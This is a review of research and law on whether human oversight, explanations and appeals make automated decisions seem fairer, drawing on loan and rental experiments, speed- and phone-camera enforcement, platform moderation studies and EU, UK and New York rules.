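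Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair participants considered the procedure in a loan experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The 267 participants read about a bank that used an algorithm to assess a loan applicant and turned the applicant down. Different versions of the story varied whether the process included human oversight, an explanation and a right to contest the result. Participants then answered seven questions about the fairness of the procedure, including whether the applicant had a voice and whether the process was consistent and unbiased.

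The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data were 7.4 times as likely if oversight had no effect as under the alternative they tested. But each half of the sample had only about 133 people, so the estimate has a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

In the loan experiment, the algorithm assessed every application, and a bank employee stepped in only when the algorithm was not confident in its result. This is quite different from a judge's final say, because no human would review a mistake that the algorithm made with confidence. It most resembles the procedure in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study in which an official only sometimes made an analysis. That procedure scored 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The loan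 experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size, so the two results are compatible.

The number of cases a human checks is probably not the whole explanation. An earlier study by Ruotong Wang and colleagues also found no significant benefit, even though a human supervised every decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) explain the conflicting findings by distinguishing supervisory control, in which the system decides and a human watches for errors, from advisory control, in which a human weighs the system's assessment and decides. The studies that found no benefit used supervisory control.

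To study advisory control, the team used a system the city of Amsterdam designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Many wanted someone who could consider their circumstances and whom they could argue with, and one asked for "a real person who is available to explain". The researchers then gave each of 223 people one of two accounts. In one, the AI assessed a reported property and its output determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's assessment and used their own judgement to decide.

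People thought the arrangement in which a civil servant made the decision was more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and they may also have thought it had more integrity. Benevolence is close to what this literature calls trustworthy motives. Perceived ability and integrity were related to how fair people found the process. But the experiment did not include a civil servant who only supervised the AI, so it supports the distinction between deciding and supervising only indirectly.

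*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) provides more evidence that supervision adds little. The paper reports nine surveys of 384 to 538 Americans each, in which people read 20 to 30 short cases about companies' use of algorithms. In these cases, an algorithm chose which online adverts or songs someone got, removed videos, selected job applicants or settled insurance claims. For each case, people used a slider to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to +100.

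In four of the surveys, some cases added that the company had hired a professional to oversee the automated decision. This never raised perceived legitimacy compared with only notifying people that a computer program had made the decision, and in one survey legitimacy was 6.5 points lower. The professional worked for the company and, as far as respondents knew, might never have changed a decision. The table compares the studies.

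| Study | What the human did | Result compared with the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, courts | Reviewed a recommendation and decided | Gap with a human judge closed overall |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, public services | Always analysed the case and decided | Fairer by 0.56 points out of 7 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, public services | Sometimes analysed the case, usually followed the algorithm | Fairer by 0.20 points |
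| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Considered an assessment and decided | Seen as more able and benevolent |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Checked cases the algorithm was unsure of | No detectable difference |
| Martin and Waldman, companies | Oversaw the automated decision | No gain over a simple notice |

The pattern fits the relational account. A judge who decides a case, even badly, takes a position on what should happen to someone, whereas an employee who monitors software may never learn that a particular applicant exists. But the studies also differed in sample size, setting and what they measured. No experiment has compared a human who decides with one who supervises while keeping the amount of work the same. Such an experiment would show whether people respond to the human's authority or to the attention they assume comes with it.

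### What a right of appeal is worth

In the same loan experiment, a right to contest the decision clearly made the procedure seem fairer. In one version of the story, Kim could object and give new information to the system that had made the decision. In another, Kim could ask a human who had played no part in the decision to make a new one from the original information. Both versions were rated fairer than one with no way to contest the decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly from each other.

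This is relevant to a question the hiring experiment left open. An appeal helped even when it went back to the same system, so appeals may have value apart from access to a person. But each group had only about 90 people, and the two appeals also differed in whether Kim could add new information. On the single question about ethics, people rated the appeal to a new human higher, so they may still think a person should be involved by that stage.

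The overall gain probably overstates how much fairer the process seemed. By far the largest change was in whether participants thought the decision could be corrected, which the stories had more or less told them. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice changed less. On a scale from −3 to +3, they averaged −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human, so people still thought Kim had little say even with an appeal. In the version without an appeal, the bank also blamed a lack of time, which may have annoyed participants and made the appeals look better by comparison.

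In a survey by Martin and Waldman that varied both the appeal process and the outcome, the chance to appeal to a review board raised perceived legitimacy by 8.3 points compared with a simple notice, while a bad outcome lowered it by 27.4. In another of their surveys, which described only the decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered it by 43.9 points. The appeal in the first survey made up for less than a third of the loss in perceived legitimacy, whereas Tyler's research on police and courts suggests that fair procedure can do much to reconcile people to a loss. However, Martin and Waldman's participants were judging other people's outcomes.

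The appeal helped much less when the basis for the decision was flawed. In two surveys, some cases described a program that had relied partly on the person's race or on the day of the week. When the program used race, perceived legitimacy fell by about 40 points or more, and an appeal raised it by only between one and two points, too little to distinguish from zero. If the city's system had marked the woman down for her race, offering her a review would not make that decision acceptable. This also limits human-washing, but only where people find out what the system did.

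Not every appeal makes a process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved people's sense of fairness. According to Wang and colleagues, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Speed matters in the rent case because a three-month review may come after an eviction. A right of appeal in an experiment, where reviews are instant and free, may therefore be more attractive than a real one.

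Some people may not be able to use an appeal at all. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of access to public services in the United States and India, found that marginalised people needed to know why they had been refused, but that this was not enough, because some feared the consequences of challenging a decision and others had no access to legal knowledge. The study also questions whether human review is enough to make an automated process accountable. Most of the experiments took place online, with people who had little reason to fear the institution they were judging. Their ratings show that people like having a right of appeal, but not whether a tenant afraid of losing her home would use it.

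## Does fair procedure change behaviour when machines enforce rules?

Fair procedure may change behaviour, but the measured effects are small. In two field trials, people who had broken a rule were slightly less likely to break it again if they received a message meant to show that the enforcement was fair. One trial involved speed-camera fines and the other involved posts removed from Facebook. Both messages also taught people something about the rules, so the effect may not have come from fair treatment. Neither trial compared a machine with a human. But both recorded what people did afterwards, while most studies of AI decisions record only what people say about imagined cases.

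### Which systems use AI?

A speed camera measures a car's speed and photographs it. *Mechanical Law Enforcement* (Cooper, 2010) describes British guidelines that suggested a penalty notice for anyone driving 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Applying that threshold takes only arithmetic, so it doesn't require AI. Detecting phone use is harder because someone or something must judge whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone. *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Queensland, AI software searches the images for phone use and a person checks the ones it flags before any driver gets a fine.

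Online platforms combine several methods. According to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), algorithms sort posts and carry out some steps automatically, while human moderators get the unclear or sensitive cases. The systems in this section therefore differ a good deal:

| System | What the machine does | What people do | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | Compares a car's speed with a fixed limit | Process the fines | No |
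| Phone-detection cameras | Picks out images that seem to show a phone | Check each of those images | Yes |
| Facebook and Twitter removals | Helps to find posts that may break the rules | Review some of them | Partly |
| Reddit bots | Often applies a simple test, such as the age of an account | Set the tests | Often not |
| Nextdoor's filter | Scores how offensive a post is | Nothing before the filter hides the post | Yes |

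Speed cameras show how people respond when nobody stops them, hears them out or explains the penalty in person. Much AI enforcement is equally impersonal, so a letter that changes drivers' behaviour when sent with a speeding fine might also do so when sent with a fine for using a phone. Speed cameras are a poorer guide to disputes over what AI has inferred. Voice has more practical value in those disputes, because a driver can say little against a reading of 50 mph in a 40 mph zone but may have a good answer if software has mistaken a wallet for a phone.

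### A letter with a speeding fine

When a speed camera in Queensland catches a car speeding, the registered owner gets a fine in the post. In a 2023 study that Truelove and colleagues summarise, Lyndel Bates and colleagues tested whether adding a letter to the fine would make these drivers less likely to speed again. In late August and early September 2017, they randomly assigned batches of fines to go out either as usual or with the letter. After dropping incomplete records, they had 16,155 drivers, of whom 8,209 got the letter.

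The letter gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes in Queensland and described how road policing helps reduce that number. It also explained how the authorities set speed limits and said that camera fines pay for things like road improvements and safety education. The researchers took some of this from the script police had used in the Queensland breath-test trial, and some from a British letter that said no driver means to kill. They hoped to convey neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives.

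They then compared official offence records for the 12 months before and after the fine. Drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11% less likely to get another speeding fine. The letter had no significant effect on speeding among younger drivers, or on other traffic offences in either age group. If 200 out of 1,000 older drivers would normally have got another fine within the year, for example, the letter would have reduced that to about 178. The gain is modest, but adding a letter to an envelope that is already being sent costs very little.

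This is better evidence about behaviour than almost anything from the face-to-face police trials, which mostly relied on what drivers said. But it is weaker evidence about procedural justice, because the researchers did not ask drivers how fair they thought the process was. Someone might slow down after reading how many people die in crashes, whether or not the letter made the fine seem fair, and the researchers acknowledge that a better understanding of the dangers of speeding could explain the result.

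A second version of the letter would have helped to settle this. Some drivers could have received only the crash figures, in neutral language, and others the same figures with the passages about how limits are set and where the money goes. Because the comparison group got no letter, the effect could even have come from a second reminder of the fine. The researchers doubt that drivers slowed down merely because they felt watched, since the letter did not change other offences or the behaviour of younger drivers. But a letter about speed cameras would mainly remind people of speed cameras, so it might not affect other offences anyway, and younger drivers may pay less attention to official letters of any kind.

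The results also call for caution because the researchers ran four tests, for two age groups and two kinds of offence, and only one was significant. If the letter had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185). Finding a significant effect in one age group but not the other does not establish that the two groups responded differently. The researchers also randomised batches of fines, so drivers in the same batch may have had something in common, such as having passed the same camera. That would make the estimate less precise than one based on 16,155 independent drivers.

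The letter offered owners almost no voice, because they could already dispute the fine or name another driver without it. So the trial cannot show whether hearing people out would reduce speeding. If the letter worked by making enforcement seem fairer, that would support the idea that an institution can convey respect and good motives without an official present. The relational account allows for this but does not guarantee it.

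Of the tests set out at the start, the trial addresses only whether fair procedure helps at all when a machine detects the offence. It had no comparison group of drivers who got the same letter after an officer caught them, so it cannot show whether the letter helps as much after machine detection as it would after a roadside stop.

### Too consistent to be fair

Wells (2008), in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, found that many British drivers disliked speed cameras for being too impartial and too consistent, even though treating every driver alike ought to make a camera neutral. They wanted to talk to a police officer who could take account of the circumstances and use discretion. Wells analysed online forums about speed limits, held focus groups with 29 drivers and sat in on 20 sessions of a course for people caught speeding.

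These drivers assumed that an officer would stop only people who were driving dangerously, and presumably that they would not be stopped themselves, a belief that suits people who have been fined for speeding. People in Claudy and colleagues' research also preferred a human interviewer partly because they hoped to make a good impression. But the findings on race and red-light cameras suggest that discretion is less attractive to people who expect it to go against them.

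The complaint also goes beyond self-interest. Cooper points out that speeding is a strict-liability offence, so drivers are guilty whether or not they meant to speed. An officer might reasonably consider whether the road was empty or whether the driver sped up for two seconds or ten miles, but a camera does not record these things. Wells, quoted by Cooper, argues that drivers judge a system by its "ability to demonstrate discrimination where appropriate". On this view, neutrality means treating like cases alike, and a camera fails because it does not record enough to show which cases are alike.

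Cooper also describes a leaflet that Northumbria, a British police force, sent with its camera notices. It told readers that they had broken the law and that this was "an incredibly stupid thing to do". The leaflet went to the car's registered keeper with the notice requiring them to name the driver, before anyone had established who was driving or issued a fine. The Queensland letter, which came with the fine, also warned about speeding but was written to convey respect. Sending drivers one or the other at random, with the same kind of notice, would test fairly directly whether respect affects later speeding, though a police force might be reluctant to send thousands of drivers an insulting leaflet.

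Cooper proposed inviting drivers to explain themselves before the penalty process begins. He accepted that hardly any excuse would affect whether a driver was guilty, but expected drivers to resent the fine less because they had been able to have their say. The late-voice experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley gives some support for this. But speaking up can backfire, for example if a driver writes a page about a sick child and gets only a standard reply.

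Neutrality had a more positive role in a later Australian survey than in Wells's findings. Bates and two colleagues (2016) asked 237 young, inexperienced drivers in Queensland about speed cameras that measure speed at a single place and those that work out average speed between two points. Truelove and colleagues report that drivers who saw the cameras as more neutral said they sped less often. Voice, respect and trustworthy motives were not related to speeding for either kind of camera.

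The two studies may be compatible. Older drivers in a focus group can accept that cameras are consistent and still object to them, while the young drivers who speed most may be those who doubt even the consistency. Young drivers may also value neutrality more, since other young drivers in Queensland and a neighbouring state have complained that police single them out for their provisional plates. But the survey shows only a correlation between two sets of answers, so, as in Tyler's Chicago surveys, the speeding may have come before the opinions.

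### Police officers and phone cameras

In 2022, cameras in Australia caught more than six times as many drivers using phones as police officers did (312,945 against 49,397). Truelove and colleagues asked 292 Australian drivers to imagine getting a fine for this offence, once from an officer and once from a camera. They collected the answers in 2021 and 2022. Drivers rated each on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared each driver's two answers:

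| Perception | Which scored higher | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating me with respect | Police | 0.34 |
| Politeness | Police | 0.32 |
| Listening to me | Police | 0.30 |
| Making the right decision | Police (3.92 against 3.63) | 0.30 |
| Fairness | Police (4.12 against 3.87) | 0.22 |
| Chance to express my views | No significant difference | About 0.01 |
| Trustworthy motives | No significant difference | About 0.02 |

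The paper gives the first five effect sizes, and the last two can be calculated from its test statistics. Here d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so it is not quite the same as the d used to compare two groups of people.

The gaps are small and similar in size to the average human–AI gap in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis. Drivers also gave the camera a reasonably good fairness rating of almost 4 out of 5. Unlike many null results in this field, the two at the bottom of the table are informative, because with 292 people each answering both questions, a true difference of more than about 0.13 would be very unlikely.

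Drivers saw no difference between police and cameras in their chance to express their views, which is surprising because a driver can speak to an officer during a stop but not to a camera. Truelove and colleagues suggest that few drivers have been stopped by police for phone use, so they may not know that they could explain themselves. Another possible explanation is that people distinguish between being able to say something and having someone listen. A driver can write to the authorities about a camera fine but may not expect anyone to take much notice.

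The researchers also interviewed 26 Queensland police officers. Several said they always asked drivers at the roadside whether there was an emergency and would let them off if there was. When one driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died, the officer asked for her name and the hospital, and the driver told him to write the ticket. Voice can change the outcome here, and the officer can test the driver's story on the spot. Other officers said they never gave warnings because they regarded phone use as life-threatening, so a driver's chance of being excused seems to depend partly on who stops them.

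Truelove and colleagues conclude that the human element is crucial, but their survey does not isolate it, because an imagined police fine involves a face-to-face conversation and an imagined camera fine arrives in the post. Drivers might have given similar answers if they had compared an officer who stopped them with an officer who noted the number plate and posted the fine. A human also checks the AI's images before the fine is sent, which the drivers may not have known. The questions were about cameras, so some drivers may not have thought about AI at all. Only six had ever been fined by an officer for using a phone and only three had been fined through a camera, so the survey again mostly measures what people expect.

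### Slowing down for the camera

Drivers can obey a camera without accepting the rule it enforces. *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* (Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which visible mobile cameras reduced speeding only until drivers were about 1,500 metres past them. Tyler similarly remarks that people obey while a police officer stands in front of them.

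In their own survey of 1,168 Australian drivers, respondents rated the outcomes of visible speed cameras as fairer than those of hidden ones (2.78 against 2.50 on a four-point scale). They also thought visible cameras were much better at preventing speeding and improving safety (4.50 against 2.86 out of 7), although several earlier studies suggest that hidden cameras can do more to reduce speeding and crashes. The cameras drivers consider fairer may therefore not be the ones that slow them down most. The fairness comparison covers outcomes, not procedure, because the survey measured procedural fairness only for speed cameras in general.

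Drivers who thought cameras followed fair procedures were not significantly less likely to say they sped, once the researchers accounted for their other views. Two of those views did predict less frequent reported speeding: that the speeding law reflected the moral values of people like them, and that obeying it was the right thing to do. This held both for going slightly over the limit and for exceeding it by 10 km/h or more.

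Procedural fairness may still influence whether drivers speed. In Tyler's theory, fairness works mainly through a felt obligation to obey. The researchers' model already included that obligation, so fairness should have little further effect in it even if the theory is correct. But the survey cannot show that the theory is correct, because drivers reported their own speeding and the question about obligation comes close to asking whether they think speeding is acceptable.

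About 61% of the drivers had used technology that warns them about cameras, such as a navigation app. These drivers reported more speeding than the others and had noticed more hidden cameras. They may have sped more because of the app or installed it because they liked to speed. This complicates any study that counts fines, because a driver with a good app can go a year without a fine and never slow down between cameras. In the letter trial, random assignment should have put about as many app users in each group, but some drivers could in principle have responded to the letter by watching for cameras instead of their speed.

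### Removed posts on Facebook and Twitter

Platforms can record every later violation they detect, which makes them useful for studying compliance. Tyler, Katsaros and two colleagues published the best-known study in 2021, using Facebook users who had just had a post removed. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from Yale's Social Media Governance Initiative, summarises the results. Users who felt that Facebook had treated them fairly were less likely to break its rules again, after the researchers adjusted for how often they had broken them before.

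In the second part of the study, an experiment, Facebook sent extra material to randomly chosen users in the week after the removal. These users broke the rules slightly less often afterwards and submitted fewer appeals than users who did not receive it. Because the users were chosen at random, the material almost certainly caused the difference.

It is less clear whether the experiment tested the effect of procedural justice or of explaining the rules. The original paper calls the material a message emphasising the procedural justice of Facebook's enforcement, while SMGI calls it an "educational unit about the platform's rules". Both descriptions may be accurate, since explaining the rules is part of treating people fairly. But someone who posts a photograph of their toddler in a paddling pool may not know that Facebook prohibits it, and telling them would prevent a second violation even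 if they thought the process was unfair. As with the Queensland letter, the experiment supports giving people more information more strongly than it supports procedural justice theory.

The fall in appeals is also ambiguous, because users may have accepted the decision or may now have realised they would lose. Neither is a bad outcome if the original decisions were right, but if many were wrong, a message that discourages appeals would leave more mistakes uncorrected.

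A survey of Twitter users shows how small the connection between fairness and compliance can be. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had recently broken rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Twitter had required them to delete the post before they could use their accounts again. Records for the next 90 days showed that 22% of them broke a rule again.

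Users who rated the process as fairer were less likely to reoffend. Overall, 22% reoffended, and a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a fall of about two percentage points (standardised coefficient −0.05; 0.05 × √(0.22 × 0.78) ≈ 0.02). Earlier violations were a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13, and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

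Katsaros and colleagues stress that overall fairness depended more on details of the process, such as whether Twitter had explained its decision, than on whether users agreed with the decision (0.52 against 0.35). This is consistent with Tyler's work on police and courts. But in the Twitter model, both factors affected reoffending only through overall fairness, so each coefficient has to be multiplied by the effect of fairness on reoffending (−0.05). The resulting effects are tiny, at −0.026 for process and −0.018 for agreement.

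The reasons people gave for their posts also limit what fair treatment could achieve. About a third said they had thought the post was appropriate, 18.5% said they had been defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. Some may not have been candid, but if many violations are misunderstandings, a clear explanation could prevent them without changing anyone's view of Twitter's legitimacy.

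### The problem of self-selection

The Twitter users who felt fairly treated may already have been less likely to reoffend, since nobody assigned users to feel fairly or unfairly treated. For example, a platform might have 500 easy-going users, 10% of whom will break the rules again whatever it does, and 500 combative users, 30% of whom will. If 350 of the easy-going users and 150 of the combative ones say the process was fair, then 16% of those who call it fair will reoffend, compared with 24% of those who call it unfair. This difference is larger than the one on Twitter, even though fair treatment has no effect in the example.

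The researchers adjusted for earlier violations, which removes some of this problem because combative users tend to have longer records. It can't remove all of it, since two people with one previous violation each may have very different tempers, and one may have joined the platform last week.

A second kind of selection affects who answers. Twitter showed the invitation to 186,405 rule-breakers, and 5.6% of them started the survey. Users whom Twitter had since banned for something worse could not see it. Those who took part may have been unusually cooperative or unusually angry, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Katsaros and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause and effect, and they recommend experiments that vary the procedure itself.

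The Facebook survey and the survey of young drivers have the same problem. Comparing people who got the Queensland letter or the Facebook material with people who did not avoids it, so those two trials deserve more weight than much larger observational studies.

### Explanations from bots and from people

Reddit consists of separate communities, where volunteers and their bots remove posts and often explain why in a public comment. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study how users behaved after a removal. According to SMGI, users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. The researchers estimated that explaining every removal could cut the chance of another removal by 20%, and found no difference between explanations from bots and from humans.

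The last finding seems encouraging for automated enforcement, but it too has a selection problem, because moderators choose whom to explain removals to. They may be more likely to explain one to a confused newcomer than to someone who is obviously trying to offend, and the newcomer would probably have behaved better even without an explanation. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules.

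Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, used newer data and found that bots did better than people. They analysed 11.8 million removal explanations from January 2021 to December 2025. They sorted the senders into bots, personal accounts and shared accounts that speak for a community's whole team of moderators. From each user's later activity, they calculated the probability that the user had withdrawn (by posting much less), resisted (by having an unusually high share of posts removed) or complied. Compliance meant doing neither:

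P(complied) = (1 − P(withdrew)) × (1 − P(resisted))

The compliance score was 0.045 higher after an explanation from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a team account. Zhou and colleagues think that people see a bot's message as a rule being applied impersonally, while a message from a person can feel like a judgement of them. The relational account would predict this result if most removals carry some disapproval, because a person's disapproval, unlike a bot's, affects one's standing.

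A simpler explanation is that bots and people sent messages about different kinds of problems. The problem was the user's account in 55% of the bots' messages, for example because it was too new or had too few points from other users, but in only 15% of the messages from personal accounts. Someone with a new account can comply by waiting a week, and has received no criticism of anything they wrote. The bots' advantage remained when the researchers compared removals for the same general reason, and was largest for harmful or illegal content. But these categories are broad, and within them a bot may catch banned words while a person handles hostile arguments that someone has to read to judge.

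The formula also affects what "compliance" means here. Users in the two groups had further posts removed about equally often, so the bots' higher score mostly reflects that fewer of the users they moderated stopped posting. That matters to a community that wants to keep its members, but it does not show that users became more willing to follow the rules.

The effect of an explanation's wording seemed to depend on the violation. Longer messages were associated with more resistance when a post was harmful or of poor quality, but much less so when the problem was the user's account. Messages with more explicit reasoning were associated with less resistance after formatting errors, which users can easily correct. SMGI reports that fuller explanations worked better than short tags in the earlier Reddit study. Both findings could hold if most removals are for minor mistakes, because someone who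 forgot to label a post can use the advice, whereas someone who meant to insult another user may read it as a lecture. These details need confirmation, since Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and violation, and only 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

In both Reddit studies, people who heard from a bot did no worse than people who heard from a human, which is consistent with Katsaros, Kim and Tyler's conclusion that algorithms and procedural justice need not conflict. But no experiment on a real platform has given users the same explanation and varied only whether a bot or a person appeared to send it. Until one does, it is reasonable to think that fair procedure can help when software enforces the rules, but not that it helps as much as when people enforce them.

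### Hiding posts without telling anyone

Platforms also enforce their standards by showing a post to fewer people without telling its author, which rules out fair procedure. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials of this on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial involved 100,000 users, half of whom had offensive content hidden from their view.

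In the first trial, in 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after another user had reported it. By then many people had already seen it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, an AI model from Google rated each new post and comment for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the platform hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial significantly reduced how many offensive posts or comments users wrote, or increased how often they visited the site or joined in.

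Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with a 2023 study of Facebook by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Facebook's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rules, then hid or deleted comments above certain scores. The study compared comments just above and just below each cutoff, which largely avoids self-selection because the people who wrote them should be much alike. When Facebook deleted a comment and notified its author, the author became less likely to post something similar. Hiding a comment without notice had no significant effect.

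It makes sense that people don't learn from enforcement they never notice, but the Facebook comparison does not separate the effect of the notice from that of the deletion. An author who gets a notice also learns that the platform is watching, so deterrence could explain the result as well as fairness could. The Nextdoor trials are a weak test of how authors respond, because few participants had written anything offensive. In the first trial, there was about one reported comment for every 80 users in the month after the filter began. The trials mainly show that reducing the offensive content ordinary users see does not change their behaviour.

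Grüning and Katsaros suggest combining the filter with a message to the author, which EU law now requires large platforms to send when they remove or demote a post. A platform could hide the same posts for everyone and randomly vary the message. Some authors would get no message, some would be told only that the platform had limited their post, and some would get the rule, the reason for it and a chance to reply. Comparing the last two groups would come closer to isolating the effect of fair procedure than any of the trials so far.

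### Appeals and being listened to

Appeals are the main form of voice that platforms offer. SMGI argues that platforms too often design them only to correct mistakes, and that an "appeal" button alone gives people no real voice. It recommends adding a text box or a set of questions so users can give their side. This recommendation follows from the relational account, but the evidence SMGI cites for platforms concerns explanations and general impressions of fairness. The Facebook trial measured appeals as an outcome and did not vary whether people could appeal.

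The Twitter survey gives a hint about what users want from an appeal. It asked about seven aspects of the process, and the researchers calculated how strongly each was related to overall fairness and to reoffending:

| Aspect | Correlation with overall fairness | Correlation with reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| I understand why I had to remove the post | 0.61 | −0.06 |
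| Twitter considers my feedback on the rules | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Twitter considered my point of view | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Twitter clearly explained its decision | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Twitter treats everyone the same | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| I had an opportunity to give my point of view | 0.42 | −0.03 |

The opportunity to speak ranked last in both columns. Believing that Twitter took one's views into account was more closely related to fairness. These are simple correlations, and the differences in the second column are slight. But the first column is consistent with the responses of Australian drivers, who rated police above phone cameras for listening but not for the chance to express a view. It also fits the AI interview experiment, in which people felt heard but were no more willing to accept the result.

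Respect came first, even though users had no direct contact with anyone at Twitter. Katsaros and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the lack of contact may itself have felt disrespectful. SMGI reports that people whose posts a platform removes often feel disrespected because they believe that only computers have looked at their case, when a person may have reviewed it. It advises platforms to tell users when a person has reviewed their case. This is fair advice if the reviewer really considered the case, but a platform could also claim human review when someone spent only three seconds on it.

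With conversational AI, a road authority could afford a better appeals process than with human staff. It could invite every driver caught by a phone camera to explain what happened, and reply to the specific points each one raised. If a driver wrote that the object was an insulin pump, the system could send the image back for a second human check. None of the field studies here tested anything like this. An authority could test the effect by randomly giving some drivers no invitation, some an invitation and a standard reply, and some an invitation and a reply to what they said. It could then compare how many in each group paid, how many went to court and how many used a phone at the wheel again.

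## What do the findings imply for rules on overseeing AI decisions?

The findings support rules that give people reasons, a chance to respond and an appeal. They also support requiring agencies to show that their human reviewers catch mistakes, because people rate a process as fairer when a human has the final say, whether or not that human catches any. Current laws in Europe, Britain and New York give people many of these rights but rarely require proof that human review works.

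### What the law gives a person who is refused

Some legal protections are rights that a refused applicant can invoke herself, such as the right to be told why she was refused. Others are background safeguards, such as audits and supervisors, that she plays no part in and may never hear about.

The best-known rights are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A city deciding on rent support would usually rely on the third, where the authorising law sets suitable safeguards. Article 22 also does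 not require organisations to hear people before the decision, so an organisation can wait until afterwards to offer voice.

The EU's top court has strengthened people's right to reasons for automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. It suggested telling them how far different data would have changed the result, and said that handing over the algorithm is not enough. Both points fit the experiments. In Henning and Langenbach's German study, counterfactual reasons did almost as well as causal ones. In Grimmelikhuijsen's study, explaining a decision built more trust than opening the algorithm to inspection.

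The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that it would therefore apply to a robot judge but not to the far more common software that assists a human judge. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of a decision, even when a human made it with the AI's help. It covers "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits. The Act gives people almost no other procedural rights besides a right to complain to a regulator.

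Most of what the AI Act requires is not visible to the people affected by AI decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

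Applicants will have to wait for much of this. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for high-risk systems are postponed to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Policy Alert lists the duty to tell people about the AI among the affected provisions. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

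The EU's Digital Services Act gives stronger rights to people whose posts a platform removes or demotes. The platform must send them a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the rule it applied and whether it used automation. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they cannot use software alone to decide those complaints.

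Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now let a machine make significant decisions alone in most cases, with stricter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies mainly on an audit. Employers who use software to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races:

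impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no passing score, and it does not entitle rejected candidates to reasons or an appeal.

| Law | What a person can invoke | Procedural element | Main background safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to respond, a challenge | Reasons, voice, appeal | Assessments of privacy risks |
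| AI Act | Explanation, complaint to a regulator | Reasons | Human supervisors, testing, record-keeping |
| Digital Services Act | Statement of reasons, free complaint | Reasons, voice, appeal | Published figures on errors and reversals |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information, representations, human intervention, a challenge | Reasons (in part), voice, appeal | Assessments of privacy risks |
| Local Law 144 | Very little beyond notice | Neutrality, through the audit | Annual bias audit |

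The EU may still change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would weaken the article, which is now a prohibition with exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a compromise draft among member states had dropped this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and must now negotiate the final text.

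### Which protections win acceptance?

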